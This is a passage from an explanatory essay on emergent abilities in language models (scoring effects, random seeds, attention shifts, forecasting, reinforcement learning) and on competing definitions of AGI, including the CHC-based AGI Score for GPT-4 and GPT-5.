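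To rule out the scoring explanation, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, where lower is better. The threshold remained with both measures. The Brier score improved before the threshold, which might seem to support Schaeffer and colleagues, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement did not reflect knowledge. On four-option questions whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always gives option A 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither uses any knowledge of the answers, so only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing.

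They apply the same reasoning to the four BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's jumps had disappeared, and conclude that only the largest model did better than guessing on them. This part of their argument is weaker because they had to assume how the published scores had been adjusted for the number of options.

Du and colleagues' results support a threshold more than a leap, because scores climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2. They did not repeat the mathematics tests with continuous scores, so the requirement for a correct final answer may explain part of the threshold in those tests. The 2.2 figure is also not universal, since loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. Based on these results, they redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This definition fits cases like LLaMA-13B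 better than the 2022 definition does, because a small model can reach a low loss if it trains for long enough on good text.

### Why two identical models can differ

Training large models is expensive, so most plots of ability against size use one model per size. These plots don't show how much ability varies by chance. Developers set a network's parameters to random values before training and usually show it the training text in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and otherwise identical models can have different seeds.

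In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on addition and on a counting task, using 200 random seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models adding the longer numbers well and others failing badly. As model size increased, performance improved smoothly with some seeds and jumped suddenly with others.

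A gradual increase in the chance that a model learns a task can look like a sudden jump in ability. Suppose models that learn the task score 90% and those that fail score 5%, and the chance of learning it is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%, but the most common score is 5% at the first two sizes and 90% at the last two. A researcher who trained one model of each size could easily see a jump between the second and third, and might mistake the third size for the minimum at which a model can learn the task.

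Zhao and colleagues also found a real minimum size, but it was smaller than the size at which most models succeeded. Addition models with one layer never succeeded on the longer numbers, however wide the layer was. When the researchers varied depth, successful models first appeared at three layers and became more common as depth increased. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing marking with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. The scoring rule therefore did not create the difference between success and failure, but the jump from one size to the next depended partly on which random seeds the researchers used.

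To test larger models without training each from scratch, one experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training. The experiment repeated this 80 times for each mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero. At 10%, one cluster of these models stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more, while all the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around or above 25%.

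Guessing gives a score of 25%, so much of this difference reflects whether the model had learned to answer with one of the four letters. Zhao and colleagues make this point and add that models scoring well above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. This supports the suspicion that results on many MMLU questions change together because the questions share an answer format. Learning the format doesn't fully explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because their models already scored 25% before reaching it. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about treating a sudden rise on MMLU as a sudden gain in knowledge of history or law.

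A third experiment tested how models learn to turn English statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, even when it is not the first auxiliary in the sentence. In "the dog that can swim will bark", for instance, "will" has to move. The training examples fitted both this rule and the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary. With three layers, the models mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, as if they had learned neither properly. With six layers, the models were more systematic. Most scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

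### What changes inside the model

Research on small models has linked some sudden gains to a change in what a model attends to. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, components called attention heads determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. For example, to continue a list of numbers that has started to repeat, the model has to find the earlier copy and use what came next.

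*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. Pythia is a set of public models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The tasks included repeating a sequence, completing a pattern and working out who receives something. In the last task, the word after "Ann and Tom came in, and Tom gave a book to" should be "Ann".

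The probability that a model gave to the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is a continuous score, so all-or-nothing marking cannot explain the rise. The rise came at different times for different seeds. On the sequence-repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models usually succeeded earlier. This suggests how an ability that appears suddenly during training can also seem to appear with size. If every model trains for the same number of steps, the large ones may acquire the ability before training ends, while the small ones may need more steps.

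Just as the model improved, several attention heads went from spreading their attention widely to focusing on the relevant tokens. To test whether this shift caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the model just after the improvement into the model just before it. This change alone gave the earlier model most of the later one's performance. The rest of the network could apparently do the task already and lacked only a way to find the right information.

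They also trained new models on artificial tasks where they knew the correct pattern in advance. In one, each cell in a row changed according to a fixed rule that depended on its neighbours. With 512 cells per row, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the correct cells, the models began to learn almost at once. Longer rows made the relevant cells harder to find but did not make the rule itself harder.

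The copying experiment is better evidence for a cause than a curve of scores could be, but all the Pythia models were small and the tasks elementary. Diagnosing an illness probably depends on many patterns like the one used to find an earlier number in a list, and on a great deal of knowledge, so that ability might improve more gradually.

### Which jumps hold up and what can be forecast

GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic was largely an effect of scoring, since it disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same kind of answers by the number of wrong digits. The threshold on MMLU remains under continuous scoring, but performance rises gradually after it, and answer format can account for some sudden gains. Whether scoring explains PaLM's gain on Word in Context is still undecided, because PaLM was private and Schaeffer and colleagues could not rescore its answers. Scoring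 does not explain the sudden gains in small models that learned to add long numbers or repeat sequences, but those gains depended on random seed and length of training as well as size. None of this evidence establishes a model size at which an ability must appear.

Emergent abilities are easiest to forecast when a model's steady progress is hidden by an all-or-nothing score. Suppose three successive models get each token of a five-token answer right with probability 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. They would get the whole answer right 3%, 8% and 17% of the time, and the next score might be hard to predict from those figures alone. But if the probability per token keeps rising at the same rate, to 0.8, the next model should score about 33%. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend using continuous scores for forecasting, or much larger tests where only a strict score will do.

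Predicting accuracy from a model's loss on the correct answer works less well for multiple-choice questions. Early in training, a model may learn that a letter should come next without learning which one. The probability of each of the four letters might rise from 1% to 20%, so that loss on the correct answer falls sharply while accuracy stays at the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues found that loss fell on six BIG-Bench tasks even among small models whose scores had not improved, but they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

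Performance on particular tasks is generally harder to predict than loss, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). One reason is post-training, in which developers teach a finished language model to follow instructions or to give answers that people prefer. Post-training can change scores a great deal even when the compute used for the original training stays the same, so a forecaster has to guess what developers will do as well as how large their models will be. The paper therefore estimates a score near the top of the range that models with a given amount of compute reach after post-training, instead of one expected score.

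Forecasts of average performance can be good even when forecasts of single abilities are poor. If 1,000 abilities each appear suddenly but at different times, their average rises smoothly. The quantisation hypothesis, which both Schaeffer and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues discuss, explains the smooth fall in loss as the sum of many small skills that models learn one by one. It would also reconcile sudden gains on single tasks with the finding of Mertens and colleagues that AI mostly improves gradually across thousands of workplace tasks. A forecaster could then predict fairly well how much of an office's work next year's models can do without knowing whether they can do a particular task.

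Another approach is to look inside a model while it trains. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint, Howe (2026) tried to predict when small models would learn to continue a repeated sequence. Earlier research had found that before this ability appears, a model forms an attention head that looks at the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their seeds and used the formation of such a head as the signal that the ability would follow.

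The ability followed a median of 975 training steps later, about 15% of the run. A forecast based on loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new models in two unfamiliar set-ups. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten models in one set-up and nine out of ten in the other. The rule gave no false alarms for the models that Howe had prevented from gaining the ability, for example by removing all repetition from their training text.

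Howe also found two cases where the rule failed. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, more than doubled the delay between the alarm and the ability. A proportional rule worked better, with the head forming after about 84% of the time the ability took to appear. More seriously, in an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful in itself, the head also formed in all ten models that could not gain the ability, causing false alarms. Requiring early signs of copying as well as the head removed these false alarms.

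For a large model, 15 per cent of a training run could mean weeks of warning, enough time to plan extra safety tests. But Howe tested the method only on small models and on an ability whose precursor was already known. To forecast when a model will be able to plan a research project, researchers would first have to identify what forms inside the model before that ability appears, then check that it does not also form in models that never learn to plan.

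## Emergent capabilities as untrained abilities, and whether AGI requires them

Many people call an ability emergent if nobody trained the system for it, whether it appeared suddenly or gradually. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rely on this sense in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They accept Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that better scoring reveals gradual improvement rather than sudden jumps, and sum this up as "more is more". They think language models are distinctive because they "perform competently even on novel tasks they were not trained for". In 2023 they took this as evidence that AGI had arrived.

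### The argument from untrained tasks

MYCIN, a narrow AI program from 1970s Stanford, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments but could do nothing else. Later systems learned from examples, but engineers still chose each task and labelled the data for it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig hold that even a system trained on many such tasks is narrow, because it can do only the tasks its engineers envisioned.

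The user of a language model can set a task that no engineer envisioned. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of asking for "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". The model has to learn the word's meaning from the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, and its parameters don't change. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider this ability especially important because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training text to any task that someone can describe. They compare the models of 2023 to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose.

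If they are right about the examples, language models are not narrow in their sense. But a system can stop being narrow long before it can do most of what people do. A model that could define made-up words but failed at every other unfamiliar task would still have done something nobody trained it for. The essay's argument therefore also depends on its claim that models could competently do "pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided someone can pose it in words and measure the result. That claim was generous to the chatbots of 2023, which Morris and colleagues rated as "emerging" at most tasks. Marcus (2023) rejected the essay in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, about a week after it appeared.

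Others have since made the same claim about better models. Willison (2026) quoted the writer Robin Sloan, who thinks AGI is here because every earlier AI had a particular purpose and language models went beyond theirs. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in *Nature* in which four academics conclude that, by reasonable standards, some artificial systems are generally intelligent.

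### In-context learning as a rival explanation

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, agree that language models do things they could not have memorised, but they argue that the examples in a prompt direct the model to patterns it learned in training, which it then extends only slightly. In one of their examples, the prompt gives the sums 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20 and then asks for 8 + 3. A version of Llama 3 trained only to predict text answers 12, because each earlier answer was one more than the true sum.

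They rely partly on work by Lu and colleagues, who ran about 1,000 experiments. Models trained only to predict text failed at reasoning tasks unless the prompt included worked examples. Models also trained to follow written instructions could work without examples, but they could do largely the same tasks that the other models could do with examples. Lu and colleagues concluded that both kinds of model probably use in-context learning, and that apparent jumps in performance as models get larger occur when this ability becomes strong enough for a given task. The overlap in tasks is only moderately good evidence for a shared mechanism, since two quite different mechanisms might both be enough for the easier tasks.

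*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a more direct experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training a Llama 2 model on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian text. One version was trained only on the new language, and another on a mix that included 20% English. Both became equally good at predicting text in the new language, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. The researchers also measured in-context learning with wordless puzzles, such as inferring from examples that the answer is the largest number in a list. The version without English lost nearly all of this ability within 2,000 training steps. When the researchers limited how far the parameters could move, test performance recovered without any English. Predicting text well was therefore not enough to do well on the tests. The loss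 of in-context learning is the most likely reason, though large changes to the parameters may have damaged other things too.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already named in-context learning as the source of generality, so this explanation refutes them only if in-context learning is itself limited. Bonial and colleagues argue that it is, because a model depends on patterns from its training text and stays close to the examples in the prompt. They cite tests in which models did worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10, although still better than chance. Most people would do worse in base 9 too, so the drop alone doesn't show that a model lacks a general method. Bonial and colleagues also report that models are worse at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens when those tokens are rare in the training text, which is harder to explain if the models are applying a fully abstract rule.

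Other evidence favours the view that language models use abstraction. Berti and colleagues describe research by Yang and colleagues on language models that complete patterns such as ABA. Some attention heads convert words into something like variables, others work out the pattern over those variables, and a third group turns the result back into a word. A simple decoder could use the activity of these heads to tell which variable a word stood for with over 98% accuracy, even for words absent from the decoder's training. A method that works on variables could apply to many unfamiliar tasks.

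In-context learning is therefore a plausible explanation of how models do tasks they weren't trained on, but it doesn't establish how many such tasks they can do. Bonial and colleagues cite failures mostly from models of 2023 and 2024, and they explicitly exclude agents and systems with tools, which are now the main candidates for AGI.

### What "not trained for" means after deliberate training

For a model trained only to predict text, "not trained for" can describe nearly everything it does or almost nothing. Nobody trained it specifically to translate, but its training text probably included phrase books, bilingual websites and grammar lessons. Developers have since made the phrase even less clear by deliberately training models on many tasks. Bonial and colleagues point out that testers must now check whether their tasks overlap with the developers' training tasks, which is difficult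 when developers don't publish them.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes the problem worse. The developer gives the model tasks whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. The model makes several attempts at each, and training raises the probability of whatever led to correct answers. Nobody shows the model how to reason, yet it begins to reconsider earlier steps and check its results. Researchers disagree about whether this process creates such abilities or draws out ones already in the base model (the version before reinforcement learning).

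*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the second view. The experiment used 29 school mathematics problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When the base model instead made 64 varied attempts at each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate was 23.5% per attempt, which is too high for lucky guessing. For these problems, reinforcement learning made the model reliable at what it could already do some of the time.

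Small interventions may be enough to bring out such abilities. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can do nearly as well as its version after reinforcement learning if the researchers choose the first two tokens of its answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports similar success, with no further training, from a sampling method that favours responses to which the base model already assigns a high probability.

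These methods work less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried the sampling method on a four-billion-parameter model and 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and found no consistent gain. They then generated answers with the base model, but used the choice of its reinforcement-learning version wherever the two preferred different next tokens, which happened at about 4% of positions.

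| Method | AIME problems solved per attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% |
| Same opening, plus the base model's own top choice wherever the two disagree | 14.7% |
| The trained version's choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained version alone | 19.3% |

The base model evidently had most of the skill needed to write a solution, since it wrote about 96% of the tokens in responses that did almost as well as the trained version's. But following its own preferences where the two models differed recovered little of the gain, so reinforcement learning had taught the trained version to make choices that the base model usually would not. These choices had a larger effect than their 4% share of the tokens suggests, because each token from the trained version changes what the base model writes next. The mixed responses were nearly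 twice as long as the base model's own.

Some evidence suggests that longer training adds new abilities. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, accuracy seemed to have levelled off at 30%, but 2,000 more training steps raised it to about 41%. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a significant one by the end. The second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the features may have been present but inactive early in training.

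*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that both sides could be right, because reinforcement learning improves simple skills until the model can combine them in ways it previously could not. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right half the time. If errors are independent, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 90% raises the rate for the whole problem to about 35%. The base model could already do each step, but anyone who had watched it make 100 attempts would probably think the ability to solve the problem was new. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved.

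Whichever side is right, the mathematical skill of these models is a poor example of an untrained ability. Either developers created it on purpose through reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning brought out a skill the model already had from text that probably included a lot of worked mathematics. Better evidence would come from tasks unlike anything in either stage of training, for instance if training on mathematics made a model better at planning a hospital rota.

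### Emergence as a simpler description

For emergence in the complexity-science sense, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, require a system to organise itself so that a new and simpler description is enough to predict what it does. An engineer designing a water pipe, for example, uses pressure and flow and can ignore individual molecules. Emergence in this sense has little to do with what anyone trained or expected. Krakauer and colleagues say the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold.

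| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More components of the same kind produce a new organisation with a simpler description | Many molecules form a fluid with a pressure |
| Criticality | A rapid change produces such an organisation | Iron becomes magnetic as it cools past a certain temperature |
| Compression | The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them | A network trained on lists of moves forms a map of the game board |
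| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" for encoding many patterns | A few kinds of visual filter describe many images |
| Generalisation | Abilities from one task help with different ones | Brain maps of physical space also handle non-spatial information |

A sudden jump in test scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. If a programmer adds the last line to a program and it starts working, its performance jumps, but nothing has emerged. Language models are especially hard to judge because training adjusts every parameter to fit a huge body of human knowledge. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-in" emergence, in contrast to the "knowledge-out" emergence of fluids and crystals, where complex behaviour comes from simple parts following simple rules. An impressive answer may reflect only the knowledge a model was trained on, so Krakauer and colleagues want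 evidence of how the model is organised inside.

They consider the evidence from untrained abilities incomplete. Accepting it would require knowing that the ability is general and does not rely on memorised material, that simpler models lack it, and that nobody could have predicted it from the training data. Even the example of a network that learned the board game Othello is uncertain, because a later study found that its supposed map of the board might be a large collection of rules of thumb.

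Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A capability is success at some task, and it is emergent when a new and simpler internal organisation produces it. Intelligence, for them, means solving a broad range of problems quickly and with few resources by reusing a few compact ideas, such as the inverse-square law, which applies to gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator has many capabilities, all of them engineered, but it cannot adapt its method for square roots to a new kind of problem. They think language models show emergent capability at best.

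One of their reasons is that a spoken instruction can quickly reorganise a person's thinking. In an experiment they cite, people and monkeys learned two sets of associations between symbols. Both species could learn the underlying structure by trial and error, but a few words of explanation gave people the same pattern of brain activity within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated this in a language model.

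### A workspace inside Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) supplies some of the internal evidence they asked for, from a study of Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues found the pattern of internal activity that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. Only about 25 of these patterns are strongly active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity.

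This small part has a large effect on reasoning. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents "spider" internally without writing the word. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 questions with a hidden intermediate step, swapping the part of a concept inside this workspace changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger part outside it did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers kept the change from spreading into the workspace.

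Routine processing can run without the workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was handling a Spanish passage, it named the wrong language and gave a French author as an example, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists whose theory inspired the study, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that developers neither designed this division into the model nor explicitly trained for it. The neuroscientists think it formed because it is useful for flexible planning.

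Compression is the best supported of the five conditions, since the model uses a small set of representations to reach its answers. Generalisation also has support. The researchers swapped one concept for another, such as France for China, in prompts that asked for its capital, language or continent. Across 16 kinds of question, the answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 with a stronger swap. But the questions were all familiar, so the result shows flexible use of knowledge more than success at new kinds of task.

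The evidence for novel bases is mixed. The patterns work like an alphabet, but the method looks for one pattern per vocabulary token, so the researchers' choice of method partly determines that alphabet. On scaling, the study can compare finished Claude models, but it can't show at what size a workspace first forms. Yang and colleagues provide more suggestive evidence. They found robust variable-forming heads in models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters but not in GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion, though GPT-2 is also older, so size may not be the only cause. On criticality, Dehaene and Naccache report that later layers quickly settle on one reading of an ambiguous input, but this sharp change within a single response doesn't establish that there is one as the model grows or trains.

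The workspace is a good candidate for an emergent capability in the complexity sense, but it does not yet provide a description that lets researchers ignore the rest of the model. The ordinary swap failed in 116 of 192 trials, and the fluent Spanish came from processing outside the workspace. Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives the method some outside support by reproducing a small example on an open model.

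In another result relevant to the claim about instruction, a question changed which information Sonnet 4.5 could use flexibly. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the workspace. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there and determined the answer. This resembles the human experiment more closely than Krakauer and colleagues might have expected, but the change is temporary and much simpler than learning a new concept.

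### The argument for requiring emergence

None of this shows that AGI has to have emergent abilities. The best argument for requiring them starts from the variety of human work:

1. The tasks people can do are open-ended, because new ones keep arising.
2. No list of training tasks covers them all.
3. A system that can do everything people can do must therefore do some tasks it was not trained for.

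One could object to the first premise on the grounds that only a finite number of tasks exist at any time and most new ones combine old skills. This objection defeats the argument if a definition fixes the list of tasks, as the economic definition does when it uses the jobs of 2018. It is less convincing against the all-tasks definition, because working out how to combine old skills is itself something people can do. When a government introduces a new tax, for example, an accountant who knows spreadsheets and tax law still has to work out how to apply both.

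The second premise seems to treat training as a list of separate tasks, whereas language models learn from text about almost everything. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that language might act as a programming language, so that training on enough of it implicitly programs a model for a vast range of tasks. But text written before the new tax cannot include its rules. Someone could put the rules in the prompt, but the model would have to learn from them, which is the sort of ability it needs according to the argument.

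Developers could instead retrain the system whenever a new task appears, but somebody has to notice the task, collect examples and check the results. If engineers do this, the system depends on them for part of what an employee does alone. If the system does it, the system can learn new skills, and the argument's conclusion still holds in a slightly different form.

The argument that AGI requires untrained abilities also depends on the definition requiring all or nearly all tasks. Suppose training covers 70% of economically valuable work, and a system outperforms people at all of that work but no other. It would meet a definition that requires "most" such work without doing any task it wasn't trained on.

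Even then, the argument establishes less than the word "emergent" suggests. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. A model trained on a tenth of them might get the rest right, but few people would call the other 729,000 sums emergent abilities. A defender can reply that a new tax differs from the old ones by more than one sum differs from another. That is true, but it makes the requirement about how unfamiliar a task is. The argument does not show that the ability must surprise developers, appear suddenly, or come from a simple internal mechanism.

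### Three test cases

Suppose developers train a system separately on every known task until it matches people at each one. It meets the all-tasks definition on the day of the test if "all" means all known tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would apparently call it narrow because of how it was trained. Yet in their essay they also reject what they call prescriptive criticism, the insistence that a system must work or be built in a certain way even if it passes the test. They say that if passing is not enough, one should improve the test.

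By that rule, the tester should add tasks that people invented after training ended. The same test works for a collection of specialised programs. The all-tasks definition already excludes a system that fails these tasks. If a system passes, how it was trained is no reason to call it narrow.

A system could decipher a lost script and design a new kind of antibiotic without training for either, yet fail at half of ordinary tasks, such as booking a train or filling in a form. It would not be AGI under the all-tasks definition. If the half it can do makes up half the value of paid work, it would also narrowly miss the economic definition, which requires most of that value. Untrained abilities are therefore not sufficient for AGI. They may still be a reason to regulate such a system, because developers are unlikely to have tested for dangers they did not foresee.

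The third case is a collection of 10,000 calculators, each better than any person at one kind of calculation. It has no emergent ability in any sense, and it fails the all-tasks definition because it can only calculate. Krakauer and colleagues would deny that it is intelligent, no matter how many calculators it contained. They write that a gifted mathematician is more like a maker of analogies who owns some rather poor calculators.

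The case becomes harder if the collection includes a device for every task anyone will ever set. It would perform perfectly, so it would count as general under the rule that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig propose. For Krakauer and colleagues, it would still be doing "more with more", with no compact ideas connecting its parts. No test result could distinguish the collection from a general intelligence, so the dispute is purely about whether generality depends on performance or on the process that produces it.

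Nobody could build such a collection, though, since its builders would need to know every future task. Even one narrow task can have too many cases to store. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to store the product of each, but the multiplication method taught in schools fits on a page. A machine of realistic size that succeeds at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks almost certainly uses some compact methods. Good performance with limited resources is therefore evidence about how the machine works, and a definition can require that performance directly.

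For this reason, a definition that already demands success at unfamiliar tasks gains nothing from a separate clause about emergence. The untrained-ability sense is useful as a testing rule, under which someone other than the developer should choose the tasks after training has ended. If a system completed all 300 tasks picked at random from a large set chosen this way, the tester could be 95% confident that it would fail no more than about 1% of the whole set. The same score on tasks the developer had trained it for would give no such assurance about tasks it had not been trained for.

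Emergence in the complexity sense may help explain why a system can handle new tasks, and studying it might reveal weaknesses that tests miss. But a system that did unfamiliar work using a messy collection of methods would still be doing the work. Sudden jumps in ability with model size are even less relevant to a definition. They describe how some systems acquired their abilities, and a small model that acquired the same abilities gradually would be just as general.

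## AGI as a human profile of mental abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century studying which mental abilities people have and how to measure them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws on this work to define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" (breadth and level of skill) of a well-educated adult. A system must match the adult on all ten of the broad abilities in the definition, rather than on an open-ended list of human tasks. The paper's 33 authors include Marcus, who had rejected the claim that AGI arrived in 2023, and Kevin McGrew, who specialises in measuring human intelligence.

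### How tests of people led to ten abilities

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, g, contributed to performance on all of them. But g typically accounts for only 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

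Psychologists explain much of the rest with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden factors that could make some scores rise and fall together. Suppose thousands of people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, picture puzzles and number series. Vocabulary and general knowledge scores have a correlation of 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and so do picture puzzle and number series scores. But either of the first two tests has a correlation of only 0.4 with either of the last two.

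A general factor that explains 40% of the variation in every test would produce the correlations of 0.4. The correlations of 0.7 also require a knowledge factor behind vocabulary and general knowledge, and a reasoning factor behind the two kinds of puzzle, each explaining another 30% of the variation in its two tests. The remaining 30% is luck or skill at one particular test.

Raymond Cattell similarly distinguished crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills people gain from experience, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Ageing provides separate evidence for this distinction. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier than knowledge does.

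John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies arranged abilities in three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, combines this hierarchy with the work of Cattell and John Horn. Hendrycks and colleagues report that almost all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

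"A Definition of AGI" adapts CHC's broad abilities into its ten, leaving out touch and movement to measure a system's mind and not its sensors or limbs. One working-memory task is to pick out nonsense words, such as "fleep" and "zorp", from a short list and give them in alphabetical order. For reasoning, a system must work out whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can of crisps knows that the crisps inside are mouldy. For long-term memory storage, it must recall the name of someone it met the day before.

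### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Each ability counts for 10% of an "AGI Score", and 100% means AGI. Each ability's 10% is divided among narrower skills in fixed shares. In reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth two each, and planning and inferring a hidden rule from feedback are worth one each. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for two OpenAI models, one from 2023 and one from 2025.

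| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, comprehension, composition | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
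| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently, without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from visual and auditory processing, because GPT-4 could not process images or audio in these tests. GPT-5's abilities were also far more uneven than most people's. It scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics but zero for long-term memory storage, whereas a person with full marks in mathematics can usually remember yesterday's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". An employer therefore cannot infer one of a machine's abilities from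 another as safely as with a job applicant.

A weakness in one ability can also lower the score in another. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they got the puzzles as text instead of pictures. The models could apparently reason well enough but had trouble seeing the puzzles. GPT-5 lost six points for visual processing, three for visual working memory and two for induction, so better vision alone might recover as many as 11 of its 43 missing points.

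In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and scores for models released in 2026 are hard to find. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, so GPT-5's score of 57% is a poor guide to current systems. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps but thought long-term storage would need a breakthrough. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast, but he gave no new scores.

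Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything they test. That is more than a college degree implies, so an educated adult could score lower. For example, a graduate who had forgotten calculus and could not keep a beat would lose three points.

### Adding scores or multiplying them

Adding GPT-5's scores for the ten abilities gives 57%, but multiplying them gives zero, because its score for long-term storage is zero. The two rules can be compared on the same scale if each score is written as a percentage of full marks, so that 4 out of 10 becomes 40%. The arithmetic mean is then the sum of the ten percentages divided by ten, and the geometric mean is the tenth root of their product. The table shows how GPT-5's result would change if only its storage score improved.

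| Rule | Storage at 0% | Storage at 1% | Storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 39% | 54% |
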